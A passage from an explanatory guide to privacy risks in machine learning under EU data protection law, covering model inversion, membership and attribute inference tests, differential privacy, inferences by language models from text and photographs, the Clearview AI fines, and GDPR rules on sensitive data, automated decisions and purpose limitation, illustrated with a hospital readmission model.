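In model inversion, an attacker uses the model to try to reconstruct data about a person in the training set. Fredrikson and colleagues studied this attack in 2015, using a face recognition model. The attacker chooses a name the model can recognise, submits an arbitrary image, and receives the model's confidence that the image shows that person. The attacker then makes many small changes to the image to raise the confidence. The final image may resemble the person, because the model learned the name only from photographs of that person.

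The readmission model has two categories, readmitted and not readmitted, and each covers many patients. Someone who used model inversion to find the input with the highest predicted risk would probably get an exaggerated picture of a very ill patient, drawn from patterns in thousands of records. Testing for model inversion is more important for face or voice recognition, where a category often represents one person, and for any model with a category that contains very few people.

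### Which inferences count

Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer objected in *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques* that the inference criterion in the Article 29 Working Party's 2014 opinion, taken literally, would accept only useless datasets. The criterion would rule out a finding that light smokers are three times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer, since anyone could apply that finding to a light smoker they know. But a narrower criterion has to specify which statistics are acceptable. A statistic about a city is clearly acceptable, while one about the residents of a single building may not be, depending on the building's size.

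Acs and colleagues proposed a procedure called differential testing to separate acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones. The tester anonymises the dataset and uses machine learning to predict a sensitive attribute of one person in it. The tester then removes that person's record, anonymises the remaining data and repeats the prediction. If the two predictions are similar, the inference comes from other people's data and passes the test. They accept that inferences about groups can also do harm, and want an ethics committee to review each release.

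The EDPB's 2026 draft takes much the same approach: it considers only specific and meaningful inferences, and it compares results with and without a person's record. If the original data no longer exists, the EDPB lets the controller show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population at large, though others can rebut this.

Most of the attacks that Jayaraman and Evans studied would not violate this standard. They compared attackers who had the model with attackers who did not, whereas the EDPB compares models trained with and without one person's record. If the hospital's model is the only source for some medical pattern, an attacker will infer Alex's information more accurately with the model than without it. But the model would have learned almost the same pattern without Alex's record, so the inference about Alex would not violate the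 standard.

The inference also has to be reliable enough for someone to distinguish the person and treat them differently. The EDPB does not set a percentage, but a flag that is right 20% of the time would probably not meet this standard, while one that is right 91% of the time might well do so. Success against a single person can be enough, so the assessor should examine the most confident flags separately.

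Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis if everyone in the training data has the same one. If the hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who could show that Alex was in the data would know that Alex has HIV. The EDPB illustrates the same principle with an anonymous staff survey. If a manager learns that the whole team answered and that nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical.

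### Making the comparison in practice

Training one model with Alex's record and one without it is rarely enough, because training involves chance. Two models trained on identical data can differ if the program processes the records in a different order. Hayes and colleagues found that many of their membership predictions could flip for this reason. The hospital therefore needs to train several models of each kind to see whether Alex's record makes more difference than chance.

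Doing this separately for 10,000 patients would take at least 20,000 training runs. LiRA requires far fewer. If the hospital trains 128 models, each on a random half of the patients, every patient will be in the training data of about 64 models and absent from the rest, so the hospital can use the same 128 models to test every patient. The results are approximate because each of these models learns from fewer patients than the real model. This approach is practical for a small readmission model, but for a large language model it would usually require far too much computation.

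Comparing groups of people avoids retraining. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach in Anonymeter, a free program that tests synthetic tables for singling out, linkability and inference, as the 2014 opinion defined them. The tests assume that the attacker has the whole synthetic table and correct but incomplete information about some real people.

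Anonymeter simulates attacks on people whose records were used to generate the synthetic data and on a control group whose records were not. Suppose an attacker correctly guesses the diagnosis of 60% of the first group and 55% of the control group. Most of this success comes from general patterns, and only the five-percentage-point gap suggests a leak. Anonymeter also compares the attack with random guessing. An attack that does no better than random guessing is too weak to show that the data is safe.

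When Giomi and colleagues put real records into the test data, the reported risks rose in proportion to the number of records added. Ordinary synthetic data was least vulnerable to linkability attacks. Its singling-out and inference risks tended to increase as it became more faithful to the original data.

Later work has built on this approach. *FEST* (2025), another framework for evaluating synthetic data, takes its three attacks from Anonymeter. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) matches the three risks to attackers with different aims and abilities, so that tests reflect the GDPR's standard of means "reasonably likely" to be used.

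Anonymeter's results are averages over many people, so a leak about one patient with a rare disease could easily go unnoticed. It also needs a table, which the readmission model does not produce. The hospital could still use Anonymeter to check synthetic patient records, and could use a control group when testing its other models.

### Differential privacy

All these tests cover only the attacks that someone has tried. Differential privacy instead limits how much any attack could gain from one person's record. Let A be the training program, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

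Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The condition must hold whether the person's record is in D or in D′. A small epsilon (ε) means training produces almost the same range of models with or without that person's record.

Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure and should be far below one divided by the number of patients. A program that published each patient's full record with probability 1 in 10,000 would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1/10,000, but would expose one of the hospital's patients on average.

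Differential privacy uses the same comparison as the EDPB and Acs and colleagues, but it must hold for every dataset and every attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Differential testing covers only one way of making inferences, one dataset and one sensitive attribute, as Acs and colleagues acknowledge. If the hospital trains its model with a small epsilon, it has a strong argument that anything the model reveals about Alex would have been nearly as easy to infer without Alex's record.

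The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of models for which an attacker would flag Alex. If Alex was in the training data, the probability of a flag is the true-positive rate (TPR). If not, it is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With an epsilon of 1, a delta of 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack can flag at most 2.7% of members. In the city, it would flag at most about 272 patients, along with about 3,900 other people, so at most 6.5% of the flags would be right.

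Applying the same argument to people the attacker does not flag gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − FPR) when delta is 0. When epsilon is high, only this second limit still has any effect.

| Epsilon | Most members an attack can flag at 1% false positives | Flags right in the whole city | Flags right if half the candidates were patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 6.5% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 16% | 88% |
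| 3 | 20% | 34% | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 72% | 99% |

An epsilon of 8 therefore guarantees almost no protection against this attack. To rule out the original attack, which flagged 10% of members, the hospital would need an epsilon below about 2.3. Even an epsilon of 1 leaves a considerable risk if the attacker starts with a short list, as the last column shows.

These figures are upper limits, and real attacks often achieve much less. A model with an epsilon of 8 may resist every known attack, but the hospital would have to test the model to show this, because the guarantee is not enough to prove it.

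Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences from general patterns. Jayaraman and Evans found that it did not stop their attribute inference attacks, which mostly relied on what the model revealed about the population. This is consistent with the definition of differential privacy, since removing one person's record hardly changes such patterns.

### How noise protects a patient

Suppose, for example, that the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is highest at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Adding or removing Alex changes the true count by at most one. If the noise has a scale of 1/ε, that difference changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. With an ε of 1, the average error is one patient. An error of that size hardly matters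 if 2,000 patients have diabetes, but makes it hard to tell whether a disease affects one patient or none.

Private training follows the same principle. The training program calculates the parameter change that would reduce the loss on each record, and scales down any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes for a batch of records, adds noise to the total and uses the result to update the model. The scaling limits the influence of the patient with the rare disease, and the noise hides much of the influence that remains.

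The hospital also has to decide what counts as one record. Google trained its language model VaultGemma with an epsilon of at most 2 and a tiny delta, but the guarantee covers single stretches of 1,024 tokens (VaultGemma Team, 2025). If Alex's discharge letters filled four such stretches, the guarantee for Alex as a person would weaken to an epsilon of 8. The hospital should therefore apply the limit to everything it holds about a patient. If it trains several models on the same people's data, the epsilons also add up.

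### The cost in accuracy

The VaultGemma Team tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation, whereas Google's Gemma models trained without differential privacy had all memorised some text. But VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. The team estimates that models now trained with differential privacy are about as useful as models trained without it roughly five years earlier.

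The gap between the two models may not be entirely due to privacy, because Gemma 3 is a newer design, while VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

Comparing the same model fine-tuned with and without differential privacy is more informative. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for Meta's Llama 3.2 and for VaultGemma, both with about a billion parameters. In one task, AG, the models sorted news articles by topic. In the other, MNLI, they classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

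| Model and task | Without differential privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, AG | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2, MNLI | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
| VaultGemma, AG | 90.7% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| VaultGemma, MNLI | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

Most of the accuracy loss had already occurred at an epsilon of 8. Lowering epsilon to 3 reduced accuracy by at most about two more percentage points, although it greatly strengthened the privacy guarantee. If the hospital found a similar pattern, it would have little reason to accept the accuracy loss of private training and then settle for an epsilon of 8.

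The readmission model would probably lose less accuracy than these language models, because it has a simpler task and far fewer parameters. The hospital can check this by training it both ways and comparing the errors on patients whose data was left out of training. It should also compare the errors for small groups, because an overall average could hide a large loss of accuracy for people with uncommon illnesses.

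Some of that loss may be unavoidable. By Feldman's result, a model may need a kind of memorisation to get close to the lowest possible error, and private training prevents it. For example, private training protects the only patient in the training data with a very rare disease by limiting what the model can learn from that patient, so the model will probably predict poorly for the next person with the disease.

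## Checking what the model reveals about people it is used on

The tests for identification, linkage and inference protect the 10,000 patients in the training data, but they don't protect Maria, who was never a patient at the hospital, when a doctor or an insurer enters her details into the model. Similarly, in the EDPB's bank example, the bank may refuse a new applicant a loan because of what the loan dataset shows, even if that dataset stays anonymous.

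An assessor can measure this risk by running the model on people who were not in the training data and for whom the true answer is on record. Accuracy means little without a baseline, such as the score from always giving the most common answer. Suppose a model guesses the sex of forum users correctly 80% of the time. If 75% of the users are men, always answering "male" would be right 75% of the time, so the model adds only five percentage points. If half are men, it adds 30. Comparing the model with human judges also shows whether it can infer things they cannot or only infers the same things faster.

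### Facts deduced from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine language models could infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users, including location, income and sex, from their comments. In one illustration, someone complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 names the city. GPT-4 did best overall, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income.

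These figures measure agreement with human guesses. The researchers labelled the profiles using a search engine and the names of the forums, and kept only the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of. Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 labels, so about three-quarters are missing, presumably because most comments revealed too little. GPT-4 could hardly have beaten the humans on a test that treated their labels as the correct answers, but it worked about 240 times faster at a hundredth of the cost. Deleting place names and similar details with a commercial tool only reduced its accuracy on location from about 86% to 55%.

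Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, checked guesses against better data, the age and sex that 208 Reddit users had stated in their own profiles. They removed comments that disclosed either fact directly. With GPT-4o, an older model, their program was right 88.5% of the time for sex and 80.8% for age, counting any range that contained the true age as correct. A simpler method that put a user's whole history into one prompt was more accurate. The program typically based a guess on about 3% of a person's posts, so a user who wanted to prevent the guess would have to know which posts to delete.

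Newer models also act as assistants that remember private facts about their users and write to other people for them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hotel or a colleague could infer a user's health, religion or finances from such messages. For example, an assistant might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies without mentioning diabetes. Even when the models were instructed to protect privacy, their messages revealed the attribute in 25.2% of cases for GPT-6.1-Sol, 16.3% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 16.2% for Sonnet-5.5. All three stated it outright in fewer than 1% of cases.

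Those percentages exclude guesses that would have succeeded without the private facts. However, the users were invented, and another model played the recipient and was allowed three guesses. A case counted if any of five sample replies revealed the attribute, so a single reply would reveal it less often.

The evidence on mental health is mixed. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports 94.9% accuracy in naming people's current or past conditions from chatbot conversations. But about 97% of the conversations disclosed the condition in some form, so there was often little left to infer.

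In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a harder task, predicting teenagers' questionnaire answers from their private Instagram messages. Eighty teenagers with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts donated about 2.4 million messages and filled in the questionnaires. The models were better at predicting events that leave a trace in messages, such as bullying or discrimination, than whether a teenager felt supported. They tended to treat a kind message as proof that it had made the recipient feel better. Some predicted scores were close to the real ones but did not show which teenagers were struggling most, a failure that a low average error can easily hide.

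Speech transcripts also seem to reveal less. In Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues' *SPARC* (2026), models did somewhat better than chance at judging whether two podcast speakers had the same sex or accent, and close to chance at judging whether they were in the same age group. The samples were short, so a long posting history could still reveal all three.

### Where a photograph was taken

Three recent studies asked general-purpose models to locate photographs from the picture alone.

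| Photographs | Who or what guessed | Share located | Within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from California | Non-expert people | 6.0% | 564 m |
| 500 from California | GPT-5 | 17.4% | 564 m |
| 500 from California | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% | 564 m |
| 525 from around the world | GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 1 km |
| 525 from around the world | Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% | 1 km |
| 4,536 from Flickr | GPT-6.1-Sol | 17.2% | 1 km |
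| 4,536 from Flickr | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 24.3% | 1 km |

The California figures come from *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a distance of 564 metres because California law treats location data that precise as sensitive. The two models located about three times as many photographs as the people they were compared with, even though those people could search the internet. However, some photographs showed house numbers or licence plates, which make the task easier.

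*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether images could be located without landmarks or anything else that directly gave away the place. Trying to locate an image with Gemini-3-Flash cost about 17 cents. Broad features such as vegetation narrowed the search to a region, and small local details often revealed the exact location. When the researchers altered a few of those details before release, the share of images located to within a kilometre fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

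The newest results, on Flickr photographs, come from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *Where or Who?* found that specialised location programs had looked better than they were, because three-quarters of the test photographs came from people whose other pictures were in the reference data. The best program located 32.7% of the test photographs within a kilometre. This fell to 12.1% when the researchers removed the test photographers' other pictures, but only to 25.1% when they removed the same number of pictures mostly at random. The specialised programs had partly recognised the photographer. For someone whose pictures are in no such collection, as Maria is in no training data, an ordinary chatbot may be a greater threat than a specialised program.

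A set of photographs can reveal personal traits as well as location. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) profiled 251 volunteers from ten pictures each and reported results 15.0% better than human judges on traits such as personality type and leadership tendency. The volunteers had chosen pictures that hinted at these traits, so an ordinary photo album would probably reveal less.

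### Face recognition and Clearview AI

A face recognition model turns a photograph into an embedding and compares it with a database of embeddings of known people. It works on people who were not in its training data if someone has added their picture to the database. The model could therefore pass every test for leaks of training data and still identify a stranger in the street.

People are a weak safeguard against this, because few of them match faces better than the best programs. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues tested people and programs on 20 difficult pairs of face photographs. The best program had an AUC of 0.96, compared with medians of 0.93 for professional facial examiners and 0.68 for students.

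Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of faces from websites and sold searches of them, mainly to police. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying an order to stop, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The authorities found that the company had no legal basis for the collection, even though the pictures were public. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it because it had no office in the EU. The authorities replied that it was monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe, which is enough for the GDPR to apply.

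British proceedings against Clearview show how much can depend on that last point. The UK authority fined the company £7.5 million in 2022, a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal sided with the authority on jurisdiction in 2025. In 2021, Hamburg's authority had ordered Clearview to delete only the biometric data of the one man who had complained. The violation in these cases was building and searching the database, and it did not depend on whether the face recognition model had memorised anyone.

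### When a prediction is personal data

The EDPB treats a prediction as personal data once someone attaches it to an identifiable person, even if it is only a guess, as with Connor and the colour green, and even if the guess is wrong. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the CJEU held that personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts.

A person can also be identifiable without being named. In another of the EDPB's examples, several websites send an advertising company a pseudonym derived from each visitor's device, along with the pages visited. The company does not know who the visitors are, but it profiles them and chooses advertisements for them, so the EDPB considers them identifiable. If an insurer scored applicants by reference number, the applicants would be identifiable for the same reason.

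If a hospital's model estimates that Maria, a patient, has a 60% risk of readmission, anyone who calculates that figure for their own purposes needs a legal basis for doing so, must inform her, and must give her access to the figure on request.

### Sensitive facts deduced from ordinary ones

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data revealing such things as health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In *OT* (C-184/20), the CJEU held in 2022 that publishing data from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The declaration did not mention sexual orientation, but it could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could infer the official's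 orientation.

A 2024 judgment, *Lindenapotheke*, applied similar reasoning to online orders for pharmacy-only medicines. The court held that the orders were health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves.

By this logic, a guess about diabetes based on a low-sugar breakfast can be sensitive data too. The limit is unclear, because a good enough model could infer something about health from almost any shopping list, and neither judgment sets a minimum probability. An assessor can reasonably start with what the model's user intends to infer, because a company that sorts customers by likely illness can hardly argue that it holds only shopping data.

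### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a German credit agency calculated a woman's creditworthiness and a bank refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

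The CJEU held in 2023 that a credit agency's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have escaped Article 22 and the bank might not have been able to explain the score, which would have left a gap in protection. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a formula alone is not enough.

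Whether someone draws strongly on a score is a question of fact, so an assessor should ask how often human reviewers depart from it. If they do so in three cases out of 1,000, their involvement is probably a formality. If they do so in 300, the score may be only one consideration among several.

### The AI Act's bans

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans two relevant practices outright. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

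Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. This closely matches Clearview's method. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the ban does not apply to collecting pictures to train a generator of fictitious faces, because such a system does not recognise anyone. The GDPR still applies to that collection.

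Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for some police work. Wang and Kosinski's *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (2018) reports a well-known example of such inference. Shown one dating-site photograph of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, their program could tell which was which 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. Critics suspected that it relied on grooming, glasses and camera angles. A system intended to deduce sexual orientation from faces falls under the ban even if it relies on such cues or does so badly.

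The list omits health, and the ban does not cover inferences from text. A company that inferred users' religion from their posts would be accountable under the GDPR but not under this ban.

### Whether people need a new right

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people's data better than it protects them from conclusions drawn from that data. In a 2014 case about residence permits, for example, the CJEU held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not personal data, so the applicant had no right of access to it. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right for inferences that are invasive or damaging, hard to verify and used for important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify its choice of data, explain why the inference is relevant to the decision and show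 that its methods are statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

*Predictive privacy* (2021), by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, argues that people's privacy can suffer when others use data about many other people to predict sensitive facts about them without their knowledge or against their will. If enough patients agree to share their records, a company can estimate the health of those who refused. Neither individual consent nor anonymising the records can prevent this. Mühlhoff argues that the law should therefore treat the power to predict as a collective problem and regulate it before anyone applies a model to a particular person.

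The argument against a further right is that existing rights suffice. The GDPR already requires personal data, including predictions, to be accurate and used fairly. People can ask for their scores, object to some kinds of profiling and contest automated decisions, and controllers must assess high-risk uses in advance. Since Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote, the courts have strengthened these rights in *OT*, *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A further right might mostly duplicate duties that authorities have been slow to enforce.

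The reply is fairly convincing for a person who knows about a score and has lost a loan because of it, but less so for someone who never learns why an advertisement or offer did not appear. Existing law also contains no general duty to show the people affected that a prediction is relevant and reliable before using it. Mühlhoff's objection is even harder to answer with individual rights, because Maria has nothing to access or correct if nobody has yet applied the model to her.

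### The insurer and its applicants

Suppose the insurer wants to use the hospital's model to set health insurance premiums, leaving aside whether this is compatible with the hospital's purpose in collecting the data. The hospital trained the model with strong differential privacy, and no leak test has found anything. Maria applies for a policy, and the insurer enters her age, postcode area and diagnoses into the model.

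The resulting score is personal data about Maria, and it is health data. Given the reasoning in *OT*, it would probably still be health data if the insurer estimated her risk from her purchases instead of her diagnoses. The insurer therefore needs an exception under Article 9. Explicit consent is the obvious one, but consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if Maria cannot get a policy without it.

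If the premium follows automatically from the score, Article 22 applies too. With health data, the insurer would then need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and a contract alone would not be enough. Who makes the automated decision may depend on where the model runs. If the insurer runs its own copy, the insurer makes the decision. If the hospital runs the model and sends back scores on which the insurer draws strongly, the hospital is in much the same position as the credit agency in *SCHUFA*, and Article 22 could bind it even though the insurer sets the premium.

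The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation does not apply because the model uses no biometric data. But the Act classifies AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, which imposes duties on data quality and human oversight.

A more basic objection under Wachter and Mittelstadt's test would be that the score may mean little for most applicants. The hospital trained its model to predict readmission among people who had already been in hospital, and most applicants are healthier than that. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants will need hospital treatment next year, and that the model flags 35 of them along with 95 of the other 950. Only 27% of the flags would be right, and 95 people would pay more because the model wrongly predicted that they would need treatment. The insurer might still profit from using the score, since flagged applicants would be more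 than five times as likely as the average applicant to need treatment.

Under existing law, Maria could obtain her score and an explanation of it. If the insurer had entered the wrong postcode, she could have it corrected. Getting the score itself corrected would be much harder, because staying healthy would not prove that a 27% risk was wrong.

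## Setting the purpose and checking reuse

The insurer's plan also raises a question of purpose limitation for the 10,000 patients whose records trained the model. The hospital collected those records to treat people, and the principle forbids any later use incompatible with the purposes the hospital had stated when it collected them.

### Stating a purpose that rules something out

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a purpose must be specified, explicit and legitimate. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) describes a specified purpose as precise enough to show which safeguards the data needs, an explicit purpose as clear to the people concerned, and a legitimate purpose as compliant with all applicable law, including employment and discrimination law.

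Purposes are often worded too vaguely. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party considered "improving user experience" and "for commercial purposes" generally too vague. In 2014 the Dutch data protection authority objected for the same reason to Google's stated purpose of "the provision of the Google service".

A hospital that wrote "to improve our services with machine learning" would probably fail too. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, doubt that "machine learning" can count as a purpose at all, since technical writers usually treat it as a method. They also regard training, validation and application as legally distinct stages, each of which may change the purpose. The hospital should therefore say both why it is training the model and who will use it. For example:

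"The purpose is to train a model that estimates an adult patient's risk of an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge, and to use it so that ward staff can arrange follow-up care."

This wording covers a nurse booking a home visit but not an insurer setting a premium. Biega and Finck suggest that the controller also state how it will measure improvement. The hospital could add that the model should identify more returning patients than the ward's current checklist does, so that an assessor could check whether it does.

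Precise wording alone does not restrict a controller much. Biega and Finck describe this part of the rule as largely an exercise in skilled legal drafting. A video service that replaced "improving user experience" with "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely comply without changing what it does. The hospital could likewise have listed insurance pricing among its purposes from the start. Patients could at least have seen this and objected, and the hospital would still have needed a legal basis for it. The ban on incompatible use is a stronger restriction, and it applies once the hospital has committed itself to a purpose.

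### The five factors in Article 6(4)

A controller can use data for a new purpose if the people concerned consent, or if a law that meets the GDPR's conditions allows it. Otherwise it has to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists five factors:

- **Link:** how closely the two purposes are connected.
- **Context:** how the controller obtained the data, and what people expect given their relationship with it.
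- **Nature of the data:** in particular, whether it includes health data, other special categories or criminal records.
- **Consequences:** what the new use could do to the people concerned.
- **Safeguards:** measures such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The GDPR does not assign weights to these factors, and the list is not exhaustive. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* suggests that satisfying even one of them may be enough. That is hard to reconcile with Article 6(4), which requires the controller to take all five into account. For example, encryption alone could hardly justify giving medical records to an employer. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* takes the better view that the test becomes stricter as the possible consequences become more serious.

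Biega and Finck also consider a computational test, in which two purposes are compatible if their measures of success rise together. Their example is an outdoor shop that collects product ratings to recommend hiking gear. If the same ratings also improve its recommendations for hiking clothes, the shop could argue that this use is compatible. They acknowledge problems with the test, such as spurious correlations.

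In the hospital example, a model that gets better at predicting readmission will probably also get better at predicting an insurer's costs, so the two measures would rise together. The insurer's use would then pass the test, although its consequences for patients are very different. A correlation may be evidence of a link between purposes, but it cannot replace the other four factors.

Under recital 50 of the GDPR, the controller needs no separate legal basis for a compatible new use. It cannot make an incompatible use lawful by choosing another legal basis, such as its own legitimate interests. According to the Working Party's 2013 guidance, it would in principle have to anonymise the data first. Consent remains an option, but Biega and Finck doubt that most people understand modern data processing well enough to make an informed choice.

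### A forgotten test database

The main judgment on compatible reuse is the CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), case C-77/21. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server failure in April 2018. It copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and fix the fault, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker told Digi that he had accessed data on around 322,000 people. The Hungarian authority fined the company 100 million forints, about €248,000.

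The CJEU held that anything a controller does with data after collecting it, including copying it into another database, is "further processing". Compatibility needs to be assessed only if the purpose has changed. Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts, and copied it to run tests and correct errors.

According to Lexxion's summary, purpose limitation allows such a test database if the testing is compatible with the original purposes. The Court considered the link between the testing and those purposes close because a provider that cannot correct errors may be unable to deliver the service its customers pay for. *The CJEU Delves into Purpose and Storage Limitation in Digi* (2022) describes this as an expectation of a "concrete link" between purposes.

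Keeping the copy fell under the separate principle of storage limitation, which allows a controller to keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires. Bird & Bird recount that the Hungarian court annulled the authority's first decision. In the reasoning they describe, the lack of any continuing purpose did not by itself breach purpose limitation, but keeping the database for so long did breach storage limitation.

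If the hospital copies patient records to fix a fault in its records system, it is in much the same position as Digi. Training a readmission model is further from the original purpose, because the hospital can treat its patients without one. In both cases, the hospital should set a deletion date when it copies the records.

### Research and statistics

Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, provided the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89. These include technical and organisational measures to ensure data minimisation.

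The GDPR defines research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Biega and Finck point out that this makes it hard to tell what counts as research inside companies. At Google, for example, research scientists work in engineering teams, and many of them develop products.

The hospital could probably rely on the research exception for a study of why patients return, with a written protocol and published results. The exception would fit less well if the hospital only wanted a product to license. An assessor should look at what the project does, since a hospital could call almost any software development "research". Even for genuine research, the hospital would still need an exception from the general ban on using health data.

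Under recital 162, the statistics exception applies only if the output is aggregate data and nobody uses the results to support decisions about a particular person. Biega and Finck suggest that training a model on many people's data might count as statistics even though applying it to an individual would not. This seems doubtful for the readmission model, because the hospital trains it to make decisions about individual patients. A forecast of how many beds the hospital will need next winter would fit the exception much better.

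### Three uses of the hospital's records

Suppose the hospital told its patients only that it was collecting their data to treat them. It now considers using the records to plan those patients' treatment, to train the readmission model for follow-up care, and to help an insurer score applicants.

| Factor | Treatment planning | Readmission model | Insurer's scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Same purpose | Fairly close: both concern patient care | Remote: care and pricing |
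| Context | What patients expect | Some patients might expect it | Contrary to medical confidentiality |
| Nature of the data | Health data | Health data | Health data |
| Consequences | Better care for the patient | Better care for others; possible leaks | Higher premiums or refusals |
| Safeguards | Access limited to staff who treat the patient | Coded records, private training, limited access | Coding the records does not affect the premiums |

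Treatment planning does not really require the test, because the purpose has not changed, but the readmission model does. If the hospital uses the model on its own wards and tests it for leaks, it has a good argument that this use is compatible with the original purpose. The argument is weaker if it sells the model to other hospitals, because the patients did not come to the hospital to help it develop a product.

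The insurer's scoring almost certainly fails. All the factors except safeguards point clearly against it, and safeguards that hide patients' names do not protect people who pay more because of the score. The European Health Data Space Regulation makes a similar distinction for the data it covers. Its rules on secondary use, most of which are due to apply from March 2029, allow training algorithms for certain purposes but prohibit using the data to exclude people from insurance or raise their premiums.

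The answer may change if the insurer asks for the finished model instead of the records. If the model has memorised part of a patient's record and is therefore personal data, sending it to the insurer is further processing, and the hospital has to apply the same test. The rule does not cover an anonymous model.

The hospital's intentions before training matter too. If it trained the model to sell it to insurers, it was already using patient records for that purpose, whether or not the result was anonymous. Because that purpose goes beyond removing names, the hospital should not be able to rely on the Article 29 Working Party's view that anonymisation is compatible further processing if the result is reliably anonymous. Otherwise, the same argument would excuse almost any commercial use of medical records. An assessor should therefore ask when the insurer first contacted the hospital, and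 check the answer against contracts and emails.

### How the rule affects each risk

Purpose limitation affects linkage most directly. Suppose the hospital wants to join its diagnoses to a pharmacy's sales records to study its patients' shopping habits. Both organisations would be using their data for a new purpose and would have to show that it was compatible with the original one. In a simpler example from Biega and Finck, a company that collects addresses for billing cannot use them to make recommendations based on location, even though it already holds all the necessary data and could easily join it.

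This protection works only against organisations that obey the law. A hacker who steals the hospital's table can link it to a voter list whether or not that use is compatible with patient care. The rule still helps a little, because a controller with no purpose for a copy has no reason to keep it. If Digi had deleted its test database after the repair, the hacker could not have accessed it.

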